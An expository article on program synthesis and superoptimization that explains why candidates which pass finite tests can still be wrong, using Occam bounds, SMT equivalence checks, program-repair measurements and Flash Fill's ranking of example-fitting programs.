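# Programs That Pass Their Tests and Are Wrong: Program Synthesis and Superoptimization

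## What it means to pass the tests and be wrong

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what the program should do. Superoptimization, a closely related technique, starts from working code and looks for a faster or shorter version that does the same job. Tools of both kinds now mostly work by search. They generate many candidate programs, run each one on a short list of inputs with known outputs, and discard every candidate that gets an output wrong. Some of the remaining candidates are still wrong on inputs outside the list. This problem occurs in spreadsheet features that learn from examples, in code optimizers, and in searches where a neural network writes the candidates, and the defences against it differ considerably among them.

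*Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh, Fisman and colleagues, 2018) describes the older approach, in which a tool constructively proves that every input has a correct output and extracts the program from the proof. Tools that could do this at scale were hard to build. In the newer approach, the programmer supplies a template along with the specification, and the tool searches only the programs that fit the template. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), which compares evolutionary search with language models, accordingly classifies synthesizers by how users specify what they want, which programs they can produce, and how they search those programs.

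### Candidates, grammars and tests

Suppose we want a program that computes max(x, y), the larger of two integers. A tool's search space is the set of programs it can produce, and its grammar is the set of rules that define that space. SyGuS's *Specification Language*, which documents a standard format for such problems, gives a grammar for this function. In that grammar, an integer expression is x, y, 0, 1, the sum or difference of two integer expressions, or "if B then one integer expression else another", where B is a comparison or a logical combination of comparisons. Applying these rules repeatedly yields infinitely many programs, including x + 1, x − (y + y), and "if x ≤ y then y else x". Designers also write grammars for narrow tasks, such as rearranging text in a spreadsheet, and usually call these domain-specific languages.

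The grammar determines whether the search can succeed. Without the conditional, every candidate has the form ax + by + c. Matching max on (0, 0) forces c = 0, matching it on (1, 0) forces a = 1, and matching it on (0, 1) forces b = 1. The only candidate left is x + y, which returns 2 on (1, 1) instead of 1. So max needs a more expressive grammar, meaning one that can express more distinct input-output functions. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) defines a grammar as k-expressive if it can express exactly k distinct functions. The programs x + y and y + x compute the same function, so they count once.

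Suppose the test set, the finite list of inputs with their correct outputs, has two entries: (3, 1) gives 3, and (5, 2) gives 5. The simplest search that Alur and colleagues describe lists all expressions in order of size and stops at the first one that fits. Here it stops almost at once, at the expression x, which gives 3 and 5. On (1, 4), x gives 1, but the right answer is 4. The tests missed this error because both happened to put the larger number first.

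Many programs besides the smallest one pass both tests and are wrong. There are 256 candidates of the form "if a ≤ b then c else d", where each of the four letters stands for x, y, 0 or 1. Of these, 61 pass both tests, but only two compute the maximum on every input. The other 59 are spurious programs, meaning that they pass every test in the test set but are wrong on some other input. Adding a third test, that (1, 4) gives 4, removes 58 of the 59. The remaining one, "if x ≤ 1 then y else x", passes all three tests but returns 2 on (2, 7). A fourth test could remove it too, but some larger programs in the same grammar would still pass and be wrong, including ones that simply list the tested answers.

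Padhi and colleagues define correctness by a specification, a logical formula φ. A candidate program is correct if φ holds for it on every input, and spurious if it satisfies the given examples but violates φ. A candidate that goes wrong on one input in four billion is spurious in the same sense as "return x". Padhi and colleagues contrast this with machine learning, where a learned function may differ from the true one as long as the error is small.

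### Wrong by the specification, wrong by the user's intent

The SyGuS format specifies max by requiring the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of the two. "Return x" always meets the first and third requirements but breaks the second whenever y is larger than x. Neither of the two original tests has a y larger than x, so they miss the error. The error is a matter of fact, which anyone can confirm by checking the formula on the input (1, 4).

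In superoptimization, a reference program takes the place of the formula. This program, called the target, is the code to be improved, and whatever it returns is correct by definition. A candidate replacement is called a rewrite. Alur and colleagues use the average of two unsigned 32-bit integers as an example. Their target widens both numbers to 64 bits, adds them, halves the sum and cuts the result back to 32 bits. The rewrite (x + y)/2 in plain 32-bit arithmetic agrees with the target on every pair of small numbers, but when x and y are both 2³¹, the sum wraps round to 0 and the rewrite returns 0. Hand-written tests would probably miss this error, while a single pair of random 32-bit inputs exposes it about half the time. The 32-bit rewrite (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) shifted right by one place) is correct because the bits that x and y share count twice in their sum and the bits in which they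 differ count once.

In programming by example, the specification is only a set of examples, with no formula or reference program. The best-known product of this kind is Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel feature that fills in a column after the user has typed a few entries. In an example from Alur and colleagues, the user turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "FreeHafer, N." and does the same for Andrew Cencini and Jan Kotas. One program that fits all three rows takes everything after the first space, then adds a comma, the first letter of the name and a full stop. Another does the same but takes everything after the last space. Given "Mary Ann Smith", the first program produces "Ann Smith, M." and the second produces "Smith, M." An input on which two programs that both fit the tests give different outputs is called a distinguishing input.

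The three rows do not settle which of the two programs is wrong, because that depends on what the user had in mind. Alur and colleagues write the formal constraint for this task as a conjunction with one clause per row, and both programs satisfy every clause, so in that sense neither can be wrong. Either program is wrong only relative to an intent that nobody wrote down. *Automatic Programming* (2024) observes that overfitting in synthesis can stay implicit for this reason, since the expected outputs for other inputs may not be documented anywhere. Papers on programming by example still speak of overfitted programs or false positives here, which is reasonable as long as one remembers that only the user can judge whether a program is wrong.

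Writing a specification only moves this difficulty, because the specification itself can be wrong. Suppose a user who wants max writes only that the result must exceed both x and y. Then max(x, y) + 1 satisfies the formula, as do many other functions. A tool can prove that such a program meets the specification, even though it isn't the program the user wanted. *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does, and argues that code-writing language models widen it. It proposes translating informal requests into formal specifications that a machine can check. Someone must also check the translation, and *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that this must be the user, because only the user knows the intent. It proposes a specification language close enough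 to ordinary English for a non-programmer to read.

### Proof, counterexample, or no answer

Even with a perfect specification, running a candidate on every input is impractical for all but tiny input types. Two 32-bit arguments have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) reports that STOKE, a tool for optimizing short stretches of machine code, ran just under 500,000 tests a second. At that speed, testing every combination would take more than a million years.

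An equivalence check uses logic instead of test runs to try to prove that two programs agree on all inputs. It usually relies on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over integers, bit strings and similar data has a solution. The tool uses the solver to search for an input on which the programs differ. If none exists, the programs agree on every input. Tools search for a difference because, as Fitzgerald explains in *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*, solvers are very good at finding one assignment of values that makes a formula true, but are much slower and less complete on formulas with an explicit "for all". STOKE checks whether the target and the rewrite, started from the same machine state, can leave different values in the registers and memory that matter afterwards. To check a candidate against a logical formula,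 the tool similarly searches for an input on which the formula fails.

SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for communicating with such solvers, defines three possible answers. "Unsat" means the solver has established that the formula has no solution. The two programs therefore agree on every input, and this proves the candidate correct. Some solvers can also write out their reasoning for another program to check, according to *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for the widely used solver cvc5. "Sat" means the solver has found a solution, which here is a counterexample, an input on which the candidate is wrong. For "return x" and the specification of max, the solver might return x = 0, y = 1. "Unknown" means the search was inconclusive, because time or memory ran out or because the solver's method is incomplete for formulas of that kind. This answer is not evidence for or against the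 candidate, so the tool's designer has to decide in advance how to handle such candidates.

Sending every candidate to the solver would be too slow. A test run executes a few instructions on one input, but a proof has to cover all inputs, and for machine code an input is the contents of every relevant register and of memory. On the benchmarks of Schkufza and colleagues, the solver could do well below 100 equivalence checks per second, compared with nearly 500,000 test runs. STOKE generates 32 tests per target by default, so even if each candidate ran all 32, testing would get through about 15,000 candidates per second, more than 150 times as many as the solver could. A tool that needs only a pass or a fail can also stop at the first wrong output, which widens the gap. Search tools therefore rely on tests for nearly all rejections and use the solver, if they have one, only on the few candidates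 that pass.

### Three kinds of tool

Programming by example and superoptimization differ in where their tests come from and in what happens after a candidate program passes them. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) falls between the two. A CEGIS tool proposes a program that fits the tests, checks it against a specification, adds any counterexample to the tests and tries again.

| | What the tool receives | What makes it accept a candidate | How an error comes to light |
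|---|---|---|---|
| Programming by example | A few input-output examples from the user, and a domain-specific language | The candidate fits every example, and the tool prefers it to the others that fit | The user notices a wrong output on some later input |
| CEGIS | A specification and a grammar | The candidate fits the tests so far, and the equivalence check or other verifier finds no input that violates the specification | The verifier returns a counterexample before the tool accepts anything |
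| Superoptimization | A target program and a measure of speed or size | The candidate matches the target on the tests and scores better; many tools then also demand an equivalence proof | The equivalence check returns a counterexample; in a tool without one, the fault shows up in inspection or in use |

A superoptimizer can easily make tests by running the target on random inputs and recording the outputs. In programming by example, the user has to type each test, and the method is appealing because two or three should be enough. Programming by example therefore has fewer tests, and it also has no specification to check the program against.

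The harm a spurious program does depends on the setting. In CEGIS with a sound verifier, it can never be the final answer, but it slows synthesis by adding another solver call, counterexample, and search. In programming by example, the tool cannot recognise the mistake, so the wrong entry stays in the spreadsheet until somebody reads that row.

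## Why a wider search finds more wrong programs

For max(x, y), the program "return x" gives the right answer whenever x is at least as large as y, which happens on about half of all random pairs. Let q be the probability that a wrong candidate gives the right answer on one random test. If the tests are drawn independently, the candidate passes m of them with probability qᵐ. A search space with N wrong candidates, all with the same q, therefore contains on average N × qᵐ wrong programs that pass every test. This average holds even if many candidates are similar, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

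Suppose a search produces a billion wrong candidates and checks them with 32 random tests, STOKE's default. With q = 0.5, about 0.2 wrong programs pass every test on average, so usually none remain. With q = 0.99, about 725 million remain. The tests remove almost all programs like "return x", but only about a quarter of those that go wrong on one input in a hundred.

A real search space contains both sorts. Suppose only a thousand of the billion candidates have q = 0.99 and the rest have q = 0.5. On average, about 725 of the thousand pass, compared with 0.2 of the other 999,999,000. So the spurious programs that remain after testing mostly have rare errors, which a few more random tests are least likely to expose.

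If a wider grammar produces ten times as many wrong candidates with the same mix of q, the number of spurious programs also rises tenfold. Bringing it back down takes ln 10 / ln(1/q) more tests, which is three or four at q = 0.5 and about 229 at q = 0.99. Each test removes a constant proportion of the wrong candidates, so the number of tests has to grow only with the logarithm of the search space, which makes very large searches feasible.

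### How many tests a search space needs

The designer of a tool doesn't know q for each candidate, so the designer usually chooses a tolerable error rate ε and calculates how many tests will probably remove every candidate with a higher one. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) assumes that the tests are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. It defines a candidate's error as the probability that the candidate gives a wrong answer on one more draw from the same distribution. A candidate with an error of 0.01 on uniformly random 32-bit integers can therefore have a much larger error on the numbers people actually use.

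*Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter on learning theory, has the proof, which takes only a few lines. A candidate with error above ε passes m independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the search space expresses k different functions, the probability that at least one such candidate passes is at most k(1 − ε)ᵐ, since the chance that any of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances. This sum is smaller than k × e^(−εm). To push it below some small δ, we need

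m ≥ (ln k + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the Occam bound. With at least this many tests, the probability that every passing candidate has error at most ε is at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a space of a billion functions needs about 2,400 tests. Squaring the space to 10¹⁸ functions raises the requirement only to about 4,400.

The name goes back to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, who showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the data is also a method of learning. Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the theorem is correct but doesn't prove that simple explanations are more likely to be true, as readers often think. Short programs matter in the proof only because there are few of them. His example lists all possible yes-or-no rules in order and keeps only those whose serial number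 is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, that leaves 168 rules, most of them enormous, but the chance that at least one with an error of 1% or more passes every test is still under 1%.

The bound holds for any search method, whether the tool lists candidates by size, mutates them at random, or uses test scores to decide where to look next. With probability 1 − δ, no candidate in the space with error above ε passes every test, so no search for a passing program can return one. *The PAC Model*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same point about learning algorithms (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). When a finite set contains the right answer, any procedure that picks a candidate with the fewest errors on the examples will do. *Occam's Razor and PAC Learning* (2014) calls the resulting algorithm trivial because it just draws enough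 examples and outputs anything that fits them.

The bound holds only if the set of candidates is fixed before anyone draws the tests. Suppose a programmer reads the tests and writes a program that looks up their answers in a table. If this is the only candidate, k = 1 and the formula gives 300 tests, yet the table is wrong on nearly every input outside it. The proof fails at its first step, because (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that a table written in advance matches random tests, and the programmer copied this table from the tests. A correct count would include a table for every list of answers the tests could have had. For 32-bit answers there are 2³²ᵐ such lists, so ln k is at least 22m, and no m satisfies the bound.

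The same reasoning applies when test results guide the search, though the effect is smaller. Different tests would have led the tool to different candidates, so k has to count every program the tool could have reached, not only those it tried. If the tool generates its candidates without using the tests, k only needs to count those it tried.

Even when it applies, the Occam bound concerns error rates, and a program that is wrong on a single input is still spurious. For a function of one 32-bit integer, such a program has an error rate of 1/2³². To rule out that program and every worse one, ε must be slightly below 1/2³², which requires about 10¹¹ random tests for a billion candidates. The bound can help rule out programs that are often wrong, but it is close to useless as a guarantee of correctness.

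### How many wrong programs, and how likely the tool is to return one

N × qᵐ is the number of spurious programs in the space, but a user cares more about whether the one program the tool returns is spurious. The probability of that can fall even as the number rises. If a tool picks at random among the passing programs, of which S are spurious and C are correct, it returns a wrong one with probability S/(S + C). Widening the grammar raises S, but it may also raise C. If C was zero, every passing program was wrong, so adding even one correct program lowers the probability.

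The grammar without a conditional contains no correct program for max, so any program in it that passes the tests on (3, 1) and (5, 2), such as x or 2y + 1, is wrong. Adding the conditional brings in at least 59 more spurious programs, but also two correct ones. A random choice among those 61 is right only 3% of the time, but in the narrow grammar it is never right. Once the test on (1, 4) is added, a random choice among those that still pass is right two times in three. No program in the narrow grammar passes all three tests, so the tool at least reports failure instead of returning a wrong program.

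Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, treat this as the practical difficulty with the bound. The size of the candidate set determines how many tests are needed, but the guarantee helps only if the set contains the right program, which nobody knows in advance. Averaged over every conceivable target, no way of restricting the set beats any other (the "no free lunch" theorem). They defend preferring short programs on pragmatic grounds, as a way to start with a small set and enlarge it until it includes the target. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (1995), had tried something similar with programs that learn rules from data. Their search started greedy, following only the most promising option at each step, and widened in stages until a stopping rule applied. The rules it found were often more accurate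 than those from a purely greedy search or a moderately wide one. The weak point is the stopping rule, because when a wrong program passes every test, the space appears to be large enough.

The best measurements of both effects come from automatic program repair, in which a tool edits a faulty program until it passes a test suite that includes at least one test the original fails. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, studied two such tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects in eight open-source applications. They varied the search space in 16 ways, by letting the tools edit more statements and make more kinds of edit, and gave each run 12 hours. They then checked by hand whether the passing patches were correct. The results below are for Prophet, which tries patches in an order learned from past human fixes, on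 the 24 defects for which at least one of the spaces contains a correct patch.

| Prophet's search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | First passing patch is correct | First passing patch is wrong, though a correct one exists | No passing patch within 12 hours, though a correct one exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 statements | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
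| 2,000 statements and both extra kinds of edit | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Going from 100 statements to 200 added correct patches for three more defects to the search space, and Prophet correctly fixed three more. The widest space contains correct patches for all 24 defects, but Prophet correctly fixed only six. Wrong patches caused most of this shortfall, but the widest space is also about 13 times larger than the middle one, and Prophet ran out of time in seven cases.

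One of the 16 variations isolates the effect of spurious programs better. Long and Rinard kept the limit of 200 statements but let the tools build conditions that use "less than" and "greater than" or compare two program values. Previously, the tools could only test whether a value equalled a constant. The change added no correct patches for any defect. The number of passing patches that Prophet found outside the PHP interpreter rose from 2,564 to 10,968. Across all defects, the number whose first passing patch was correct fell from 15 to 11.

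Long and Rinard reported PHP separately because its suite has 8,471 tests, while no other application's suite has more than 773. Passing patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one in the other applications and by tens to one in PHP. For three PHP defects, every passing patch was correct. More tests clearly help, but the Occam bound doesn't apply here because developers wrote these tests rather than drawing them at random. Long and Rinard also acknowledge that results from two related tools may not generalise.

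The order in which a tool tries its candidates matters most when the tests are weak. Suppose the search covers 200 statements, and a developer reads the first ten passing patches for each defect, stopping at a correct one. Outside PHP, the developer would find correct patches for five defects after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order, but for only about two after reading 76 in a random order. For PHP, the developer would find correct patches for 11 defects in Prophet's order and about 10 in a random order.

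### Choosing the shortest or the fastest

A superoptimizer returns the passing program that scores best for speed or size, and this favours programs that mishandle rare cases. Handling a rare case takes extra instructions, so if no test reaches that case, a program that omits them passes the tests and scores better.

Signed 32-bit integers run from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, so −2³¹ has no positive counterpart, and negating it wraps round to −2³¹ again. A careful programmer writing an absolute-value routine adds an overflow check that returns 2³¹ − 1 for this input. A rewrite that drops the check is shorter and faster, but wrong on one input in 4.3 billion. A set of 32 random tests has about a 1 in 134 million chance of including that input. If the tests are recorded from ordinary use, where the numbers are all small, the wrong program will pass them no matter how many there are.

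Suppose the search space also contains a thousand correct rewrites, all slower because they keep the check. A tool choosing at random among the 1,001 passing programs would return a correct one 99.9% of the time, but a tool that returns the fastest would return the wrong one whenever the tests miss −2³¹, which is nearly always. Adding more correct programs wouldn't help unless one of them were faster than the wrong one. So once a search space contains the fastest correct program, any further speed gained by widening it must come from a wrong program.

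Repair tools show how often test suites leave code uncovered in this way. Long and Rinard describe Kali as a tool that only removes functionality. The defect is typically in code that one failing test runs and few or no passing tests run. When Kali deletes that code, the suite passes, but the program breaks as soon as somebody uses the deleted feature. Kali did at least as well as several earlier tools that attempted real repairs, and most of those tools' passing patches were also equivalent to a single deletion. None of these tools optimized for speed. A superoptimizer does, and it scores deletion as an improvement, so it favors deletion even more strongly.

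Ranking by length also has an advantage. If the shortest correct program has length L, a tool that tries programs in order of length will stop at L or earlier, because that program passes every test. The k in the Occam bound then needs to count only the functions that programs of length L or less can compute. Raising the tool's length limit beyond L therefore doesn't increase the risk, but adding new instructions does, because it creates more short programs. The shortest passing program is likely to be right on most inputs but unlikely to be right on the rare ones, in both cases because it is short.

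### When finitely many tests amount to a proof

For some narrow classes of program, one can choose a finite test set that no wrong program passes. The simplest case is a program with a small domain. The absolute-value routine takes one 32-bit integer, so it has 2³² possible inputs, and at STOKE's speed of nearly 500,000 tests a second a tool could run all of them in about two and a half hours. The Occam bound requires 24 times as many random tests, because random draws repeat some inputs and miss others. Exhaustive testing proves a program correct if its result depends only on the inputs tested. A routine that also reads memory has a far larger domain than its argument list suggests.

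Sorting networks need far fewer tests than they have inputs. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of operations, each of which compares the values in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. According to the 0-1 principle, a network that correctly sorts every list of n zeros and ones also correctly sorts every list of n values. A network for 16 values can therefore be checked with 65,536 tests, although 16 different numbers can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

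The proof turns any failure into a failure on zeros and ones. Suppose the network sorts some list wrongly, so that it outputs a larger value b just before a smaller value a. Replacing every input value that is at most a with 0 and every other value with 1 never reverses the order of two values. Each comparison therefore has the same effect as before, and the new output is the old output with the same replacement made. It has a 1 where b was and a 0 immediately after it, so the network also fails on this list of zeros and ones.

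This argument covers only programs built entirely from those compare-and-swap operations. A program that counts the zeros in its list, writes out that many zeros and fills the rest with ones passes all 2ⁿ tests, but turns (3, 1, 2) into (1, 1, 1). Even without counting, a program that can branch may contain a path that runs only when three values are all different, which no list of zeros and ones triggers. General machine code for sorting, which DeepMind's AlphaDev searches for, therefore needs another argument. If the code only compares and copies its inputs, their relative order determines its behaviour, so one test for each possible order, including those with ties, is enough. Three values have 13 such orders.

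Similarly, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, because their difference is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d and so has at most d roots. If a candidate and the right answer are both polynomials of degree at most d, agreeing on d + 1 different points proves they are identical. For quadratics, three different tests are enough, however large the numbers are.

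Both programs have to be in the class. Three tests were enough to single out x + y among the candidates of the form ax + by + c, but x + y was still wrong because the intended function, max, is not of that form. The rule of d + 1 points can also fail in 32-bit arithmetic, where products wrap around. There, 2³¹ × x is a polynomial of degree 1 that equals 0 for every even x and 2³¹ for every odd x. It matches the constant 0 at x = 0 and x = 2, the two points the rule requires, but differs from it on half of all inputs.

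## Programming by example: choosing among programs that fit

A spreadsheet user who types one or two examples supplies far too few tests for any of these guarantees. The tool can rank the programs that fit and return the top one, or it can ask the user for more information. *ValiAssist* (2026), a paper on checking automated feedback to programming students, finds both approaches among earlier tools. Flash Fill ranks the programs, while the data-cleaning tool Wrangler shows previews and lets the user decide.

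### Storing every program that fits

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) described the algorithm behind Flash Fill. Gulwani had studied Excel help forums, where users explained their tasks by example and experts replied with programs. In one thread, a user wanted to pull numbers such as 865-000-0000 out of longer lines. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]", and failed on a line with no bracket. The next took three characters before the first hyphen and eight after it, and failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. The final program searched for anything of the form ???-???-????, and the user was satisfied. Both failed programs fit the rows the expert had seen, so people who write programs from examples also produce spurious ones.

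In Gulwani's grammar, a program builds its output by joining pieces, each of which is constant text, a stretch copied from the input, or a loop that repeats such steps. The program finds each end of a copied stretch either by counting characters from one end of the input or by a pattern, such as "just after the first left parenthesis" or "just before the second number". At the top level, a program can also choose between several such sequences of pieces by testing whether a pattern occurs in the input at least a given number of times. Gulwani left "or" out of the patterns so that the tool could list them quickly.

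Suppose a column holds entries such as "Invoice 2041 (2023)", and a user who wants the year types "2023" next to this entry. Four programs that fit are "copy characters 15 to 18", "copy the second number", "copy the last four-digit number" and "copy the text in parentheses". Gulwani's published grammar has no building block for a four-digit number, but he notes that designers can add more building blocks. The table shows what each program returns on this row and three others.

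| Row | Characters 15 to 18 | Second number | Last four-digit number | Text in parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 2041 (2023) | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Invoice 317 (2024) | 024) | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Refund (2024) of invoice 317 | of i | 317 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Invoice 4410 (2022) ref 9981 | 2022 | 2022 | 9981 | 2022 |

If the user types the right year for each row in turn, each new example rules out one more program, and only "text in parentheses" fits all four examples.

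A real tool can't list all the fitting programs, because there are too many, so it stores their parts. In "Invoice 2041 (2023)", six descriptions fit the start of the year: after 14 characters, five characters before the end, just after the first left parenthesis, just before the second number, just before the last number, and just before the last four-digit number. Six corresponding descriptions fit the end of the year. Any start works with any end, so these 12 stored descriptions represent 36 programs. For "Invoice 317 (2024)", the tool makes the same kind of lists and keeps only the descriptions that appear in both examples. This removes the descriptions that count from the left, leaving five starts and five ends, or 25 programs. The refund row leaves two starts and two ends, or four programs, and the row ending in "ref 9981" leaves one program.

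The version space is the set of all programs in a grammar that fit the examples. Version space algebra represents such sets by their shared parts and combines them without listing their members.

The same technique handles outputs made of several pieces. The output "2023" can be cut into consecutive pieces in eight ways, which use ten different pieces in all. If the tool found 11 expressions for each piece, it would store 110 expressions, which together would represent 19,008 programs. Gulwani treats the positions in the output as nodes of a graph and the pieces as edges, so every path from the first position to the last gives a family of programs. To combine two examples, the tool pairs up the nodes of their graphs and keeps on each edge only the expressions that work for both. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, the whole algorithm took less than a tenth of a second on average.

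Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, show how large these sets can be. A user who wants "Mr." before each name in a column types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". The "M" has to be constant text, because "Roger" doesn't contain one. The "r" could be constant, or it could be copied from the last letter of the name or from the first letter in lower case. Flash Fill finds more than a thousand ways to copy the "r" and more than ten thousand ways to copy "Roger", so over ten million programs fit this one example. All the programs that copy the "r" are wrong. One that copies the first letter in lower case turns Simon into "Ms. Simon" and Benjamin into "Mb. Benjamin". A program chosen at random would treat the "r" as constant at most about once in a thousand times. Singh and Gulwani mention sets of more than 10²⁰ programs for other tasks.

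Conditions could make this much worse, because a program with a separate branch for every example can fit any set of examples without generalizing to new inputs. Gulwani's algorithm starts with one branch per example and keeps merging branches as long as one recipe fits all the examples in the merged branch.

The limits of the grammar can also expose a user's mistakes. One user shortening names typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. No single recipe fit all three rows, and the tool found no condition that separated this row from the other two, so it set the example aside and suggested "Kimberly, J." instead. If the grammar could have tested for the word "Kimberly", the tool could have accepted the typing error as a rule.

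### Ranking

Gulwani ranked programs by simplicity. He favored programs that had fewer pieces, copied text from the input instead of inserting constants, found text by patterns instead of fixed character counts, and used general patterns instead of narrow ones. He justified this by Occam's razor, but with one or two examples the Occam bound guarantees nothing, so the ranking is a guess about what users usually want. In the invoice example, his rules rank the constant "2023" and "characters 15 to 18" low, but they give no clear reason to prefer the text in parentheses to the second number.

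Fixed rules of this kind conflict with each other across tasks. When a user shortens "Mark Sipser" to "M.Sipser", Gulwani's rule correctly copies the "M" from the input. When a user writes "Mr. Roger", the same rule wrongly copies the "r". Singh and Gulwani therefore replaced the rules with a score learned from past tasks. The score is a weighted sum of features, such as a piece's length, whether its neighbours are constant text, whether it begins with a capital, and how often its pattern occurs in practice.

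To get training data, Singh and Gulwani took tasks with several examples each. They labelled a program correct if it fit all the examples of its task, and incorrect if it fit only some. They then adjusted the weights so that, for as many examples as possible, the best-scoring correct program ranked above the best-scoring incorrect one. The order of the remaining programs doesn't matter, since the tool returns only one. The features let the tool find the top-ranked program from the stored parts without listing every program.

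They evaluated this on 175 tasks from the Excel product team and help forums, with five examples for each. The table gives the results when they trained on 30% of the tasks and tested on the other 123. The averages are over ten random splits, and the counts come from one of them.

| | Gulwani's rules | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of examples needed | 4.17 | 1.49 |
| Tasks learned from one example | 0 | 91 |
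| Tasks learned from at most two | 18 | 110 |
| Tasks that needed all five | 72 | 4 |

The learned ranking added about 20 milliseconds per task, and Singh and Gulwani, both then at Microsoft, credit it with making Flash Fill usable for millions of people. The gain is large, but "learned" here means that the program agreed with all five examples, and it could still be wrong on a sixth input. The five-example limit also understates how many examples Gulwani's rules would have needed, because 72 tasks used all the available examples.

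In this literature, a program called "correct" may only fit the given examples. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) uses "correctness" in this sense and "generalization" for giving the desired output on new examples. It compares two programs that return "Y Bengio" and "s Bengio" for the name "Yoshua Bengio".

Singh and Gulwani point out that a more expressive grammar can handle more tasks but normally requires more examples from the user. A good ranking lets the designer expand the grammar without requiring more examples, as long as new users want the same kinds of things as the users whose tasks trained the ranking.

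### Errors in rows nobody reads

Some mistakes are easy to see once the tool has filled the rest of the column. In another task from Singh and Gulwani, the user wants the city from each address and gives "Cambridge" as the example. A program that copies the third word made of letters also gets Seattle right, but it returns "Los" for Los Angeles and "San" for San Mateo.

Other mistakes look like right answers. A program that writes "202" and then copies the digit before the closing parenthesis fits all four invoice rows in the table above, but on "Invoice 96 (2019)" it returns "2029", which looks like a year.

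Suppose a program gets 50 rows wrong in a sheet of 5,000. A user who checks 20 random rows has an 82% chance of seeing no error. Users tend to read the top of the sheet instead, and if all the refunds are sorted to the bottom, a user who reads only the first screen will never see an error in them.

Gulwani's prototype, an Excel add-in called QuickCode, reduced how much the user had to read. It ran every fitting program on every row, using the stored parts to avoid listing the programs. If all the programs gave the same output for a row, it filled in the cell. If the outputs differed, it filled in the top-ranked one and highlighted the cell, and the user could pick another output or type a new one. In Gulwani's tests, no task took more than four rounds of this or more than ten examples.

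If the version space contains a correct program, every cell without a highlight is right, because the correct program agreed with all the others there. A sheet with no highlights is then entirely right, even if the remaining programs differ on other inputs. Gulwani argues that this is all a user needs. In the forum thread about telephone-style numbers, the expert could have required digits instead of accepting any character, or required the first three characters to be 865. These programs may give identical results on every row the user has. Those rows are then effectively the whole domain, and the tool has tested all of them.

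This guarantee fails if the grammar cannot express what the user wants, because every program that fits the examples can then give the same wrong answer. Highlighting also helps little after a single example. When the user has typed only "2023", the program that always writes "2023" still fits, so QuickCode would highlight every row from another year.

The guarantee also covers only the rows in the sheet. Ben Zorn, a colleague of Gulwani's, had weekly statistics on web page hits and wanted the total for pages in the "pictures" directory. He gave QuickCode examples that copied the hits for those pages and wrote 0 for the rest. QuickCode succeeded, which surprised Gulwani, because the grammar had no way to look for the word "pictures". Its program instead tested whether the address contained six slashes, which was true of all the "pictures" addresses in the data and no others. If a later week's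 list had included a page directly inside the "pictures" directory, with only five slashes, the same program would have counted its hits as 0, and the user would have seen only a total that was slightly too low.

### Asking about a distinguishing input

A tool can look for an input that would reveal an error instead of waiting for the user to notice one. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) presents a synthesizer built on this idea. The synthesizer needs an oracle, meaning anything that returns the right output for any input the tool chooses. Unlike the counterexample-guided method, it needs no full specification. The candidates are programs without loops, assembled from a fixed library of components such as additions and shifts. *Sciduction* (2012) describes the procedure as follows.

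1. The tool picks one or more random inputs and asks the oracle for their outputs.
2. An SMT solver finds a program from the library that fits all the examples so far.
3. The solver looks for another program that also fits them, together with a distinguishing input for the two.
4. If the solver finds one, the tool asks the oracle for the output there, adds the result to the examples, and returns to step 2. At least one of the two programs now fails.
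5. If the solver proves that no such program and input exist, the tool returns the program it has.

The number of rounds depends on how many examples it takes to single out one function in the library, and *Sciduction* reports that this number was small in practice.

Jha and colleagues used the method on malware whose writers had deliberately made the code hard to read. The obfuscated program can act as the oracle, since the tool can run it on any input. In one case, a confusing loop full of flags multiplied its input y by 45. In less than half a second, the tool replaced it with four operations that compute 5y as 4y + y and then 45y as 40y + 5y.

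If the library contains a program equivalent to the oracle, the result is correct. That program fits every answer the oracle gives, so no example removes it. When the tool stops, all the remaining programs compute the same function, which must be the right one. If the library is too small, the tool may find no program that fits, or return a wrong one.

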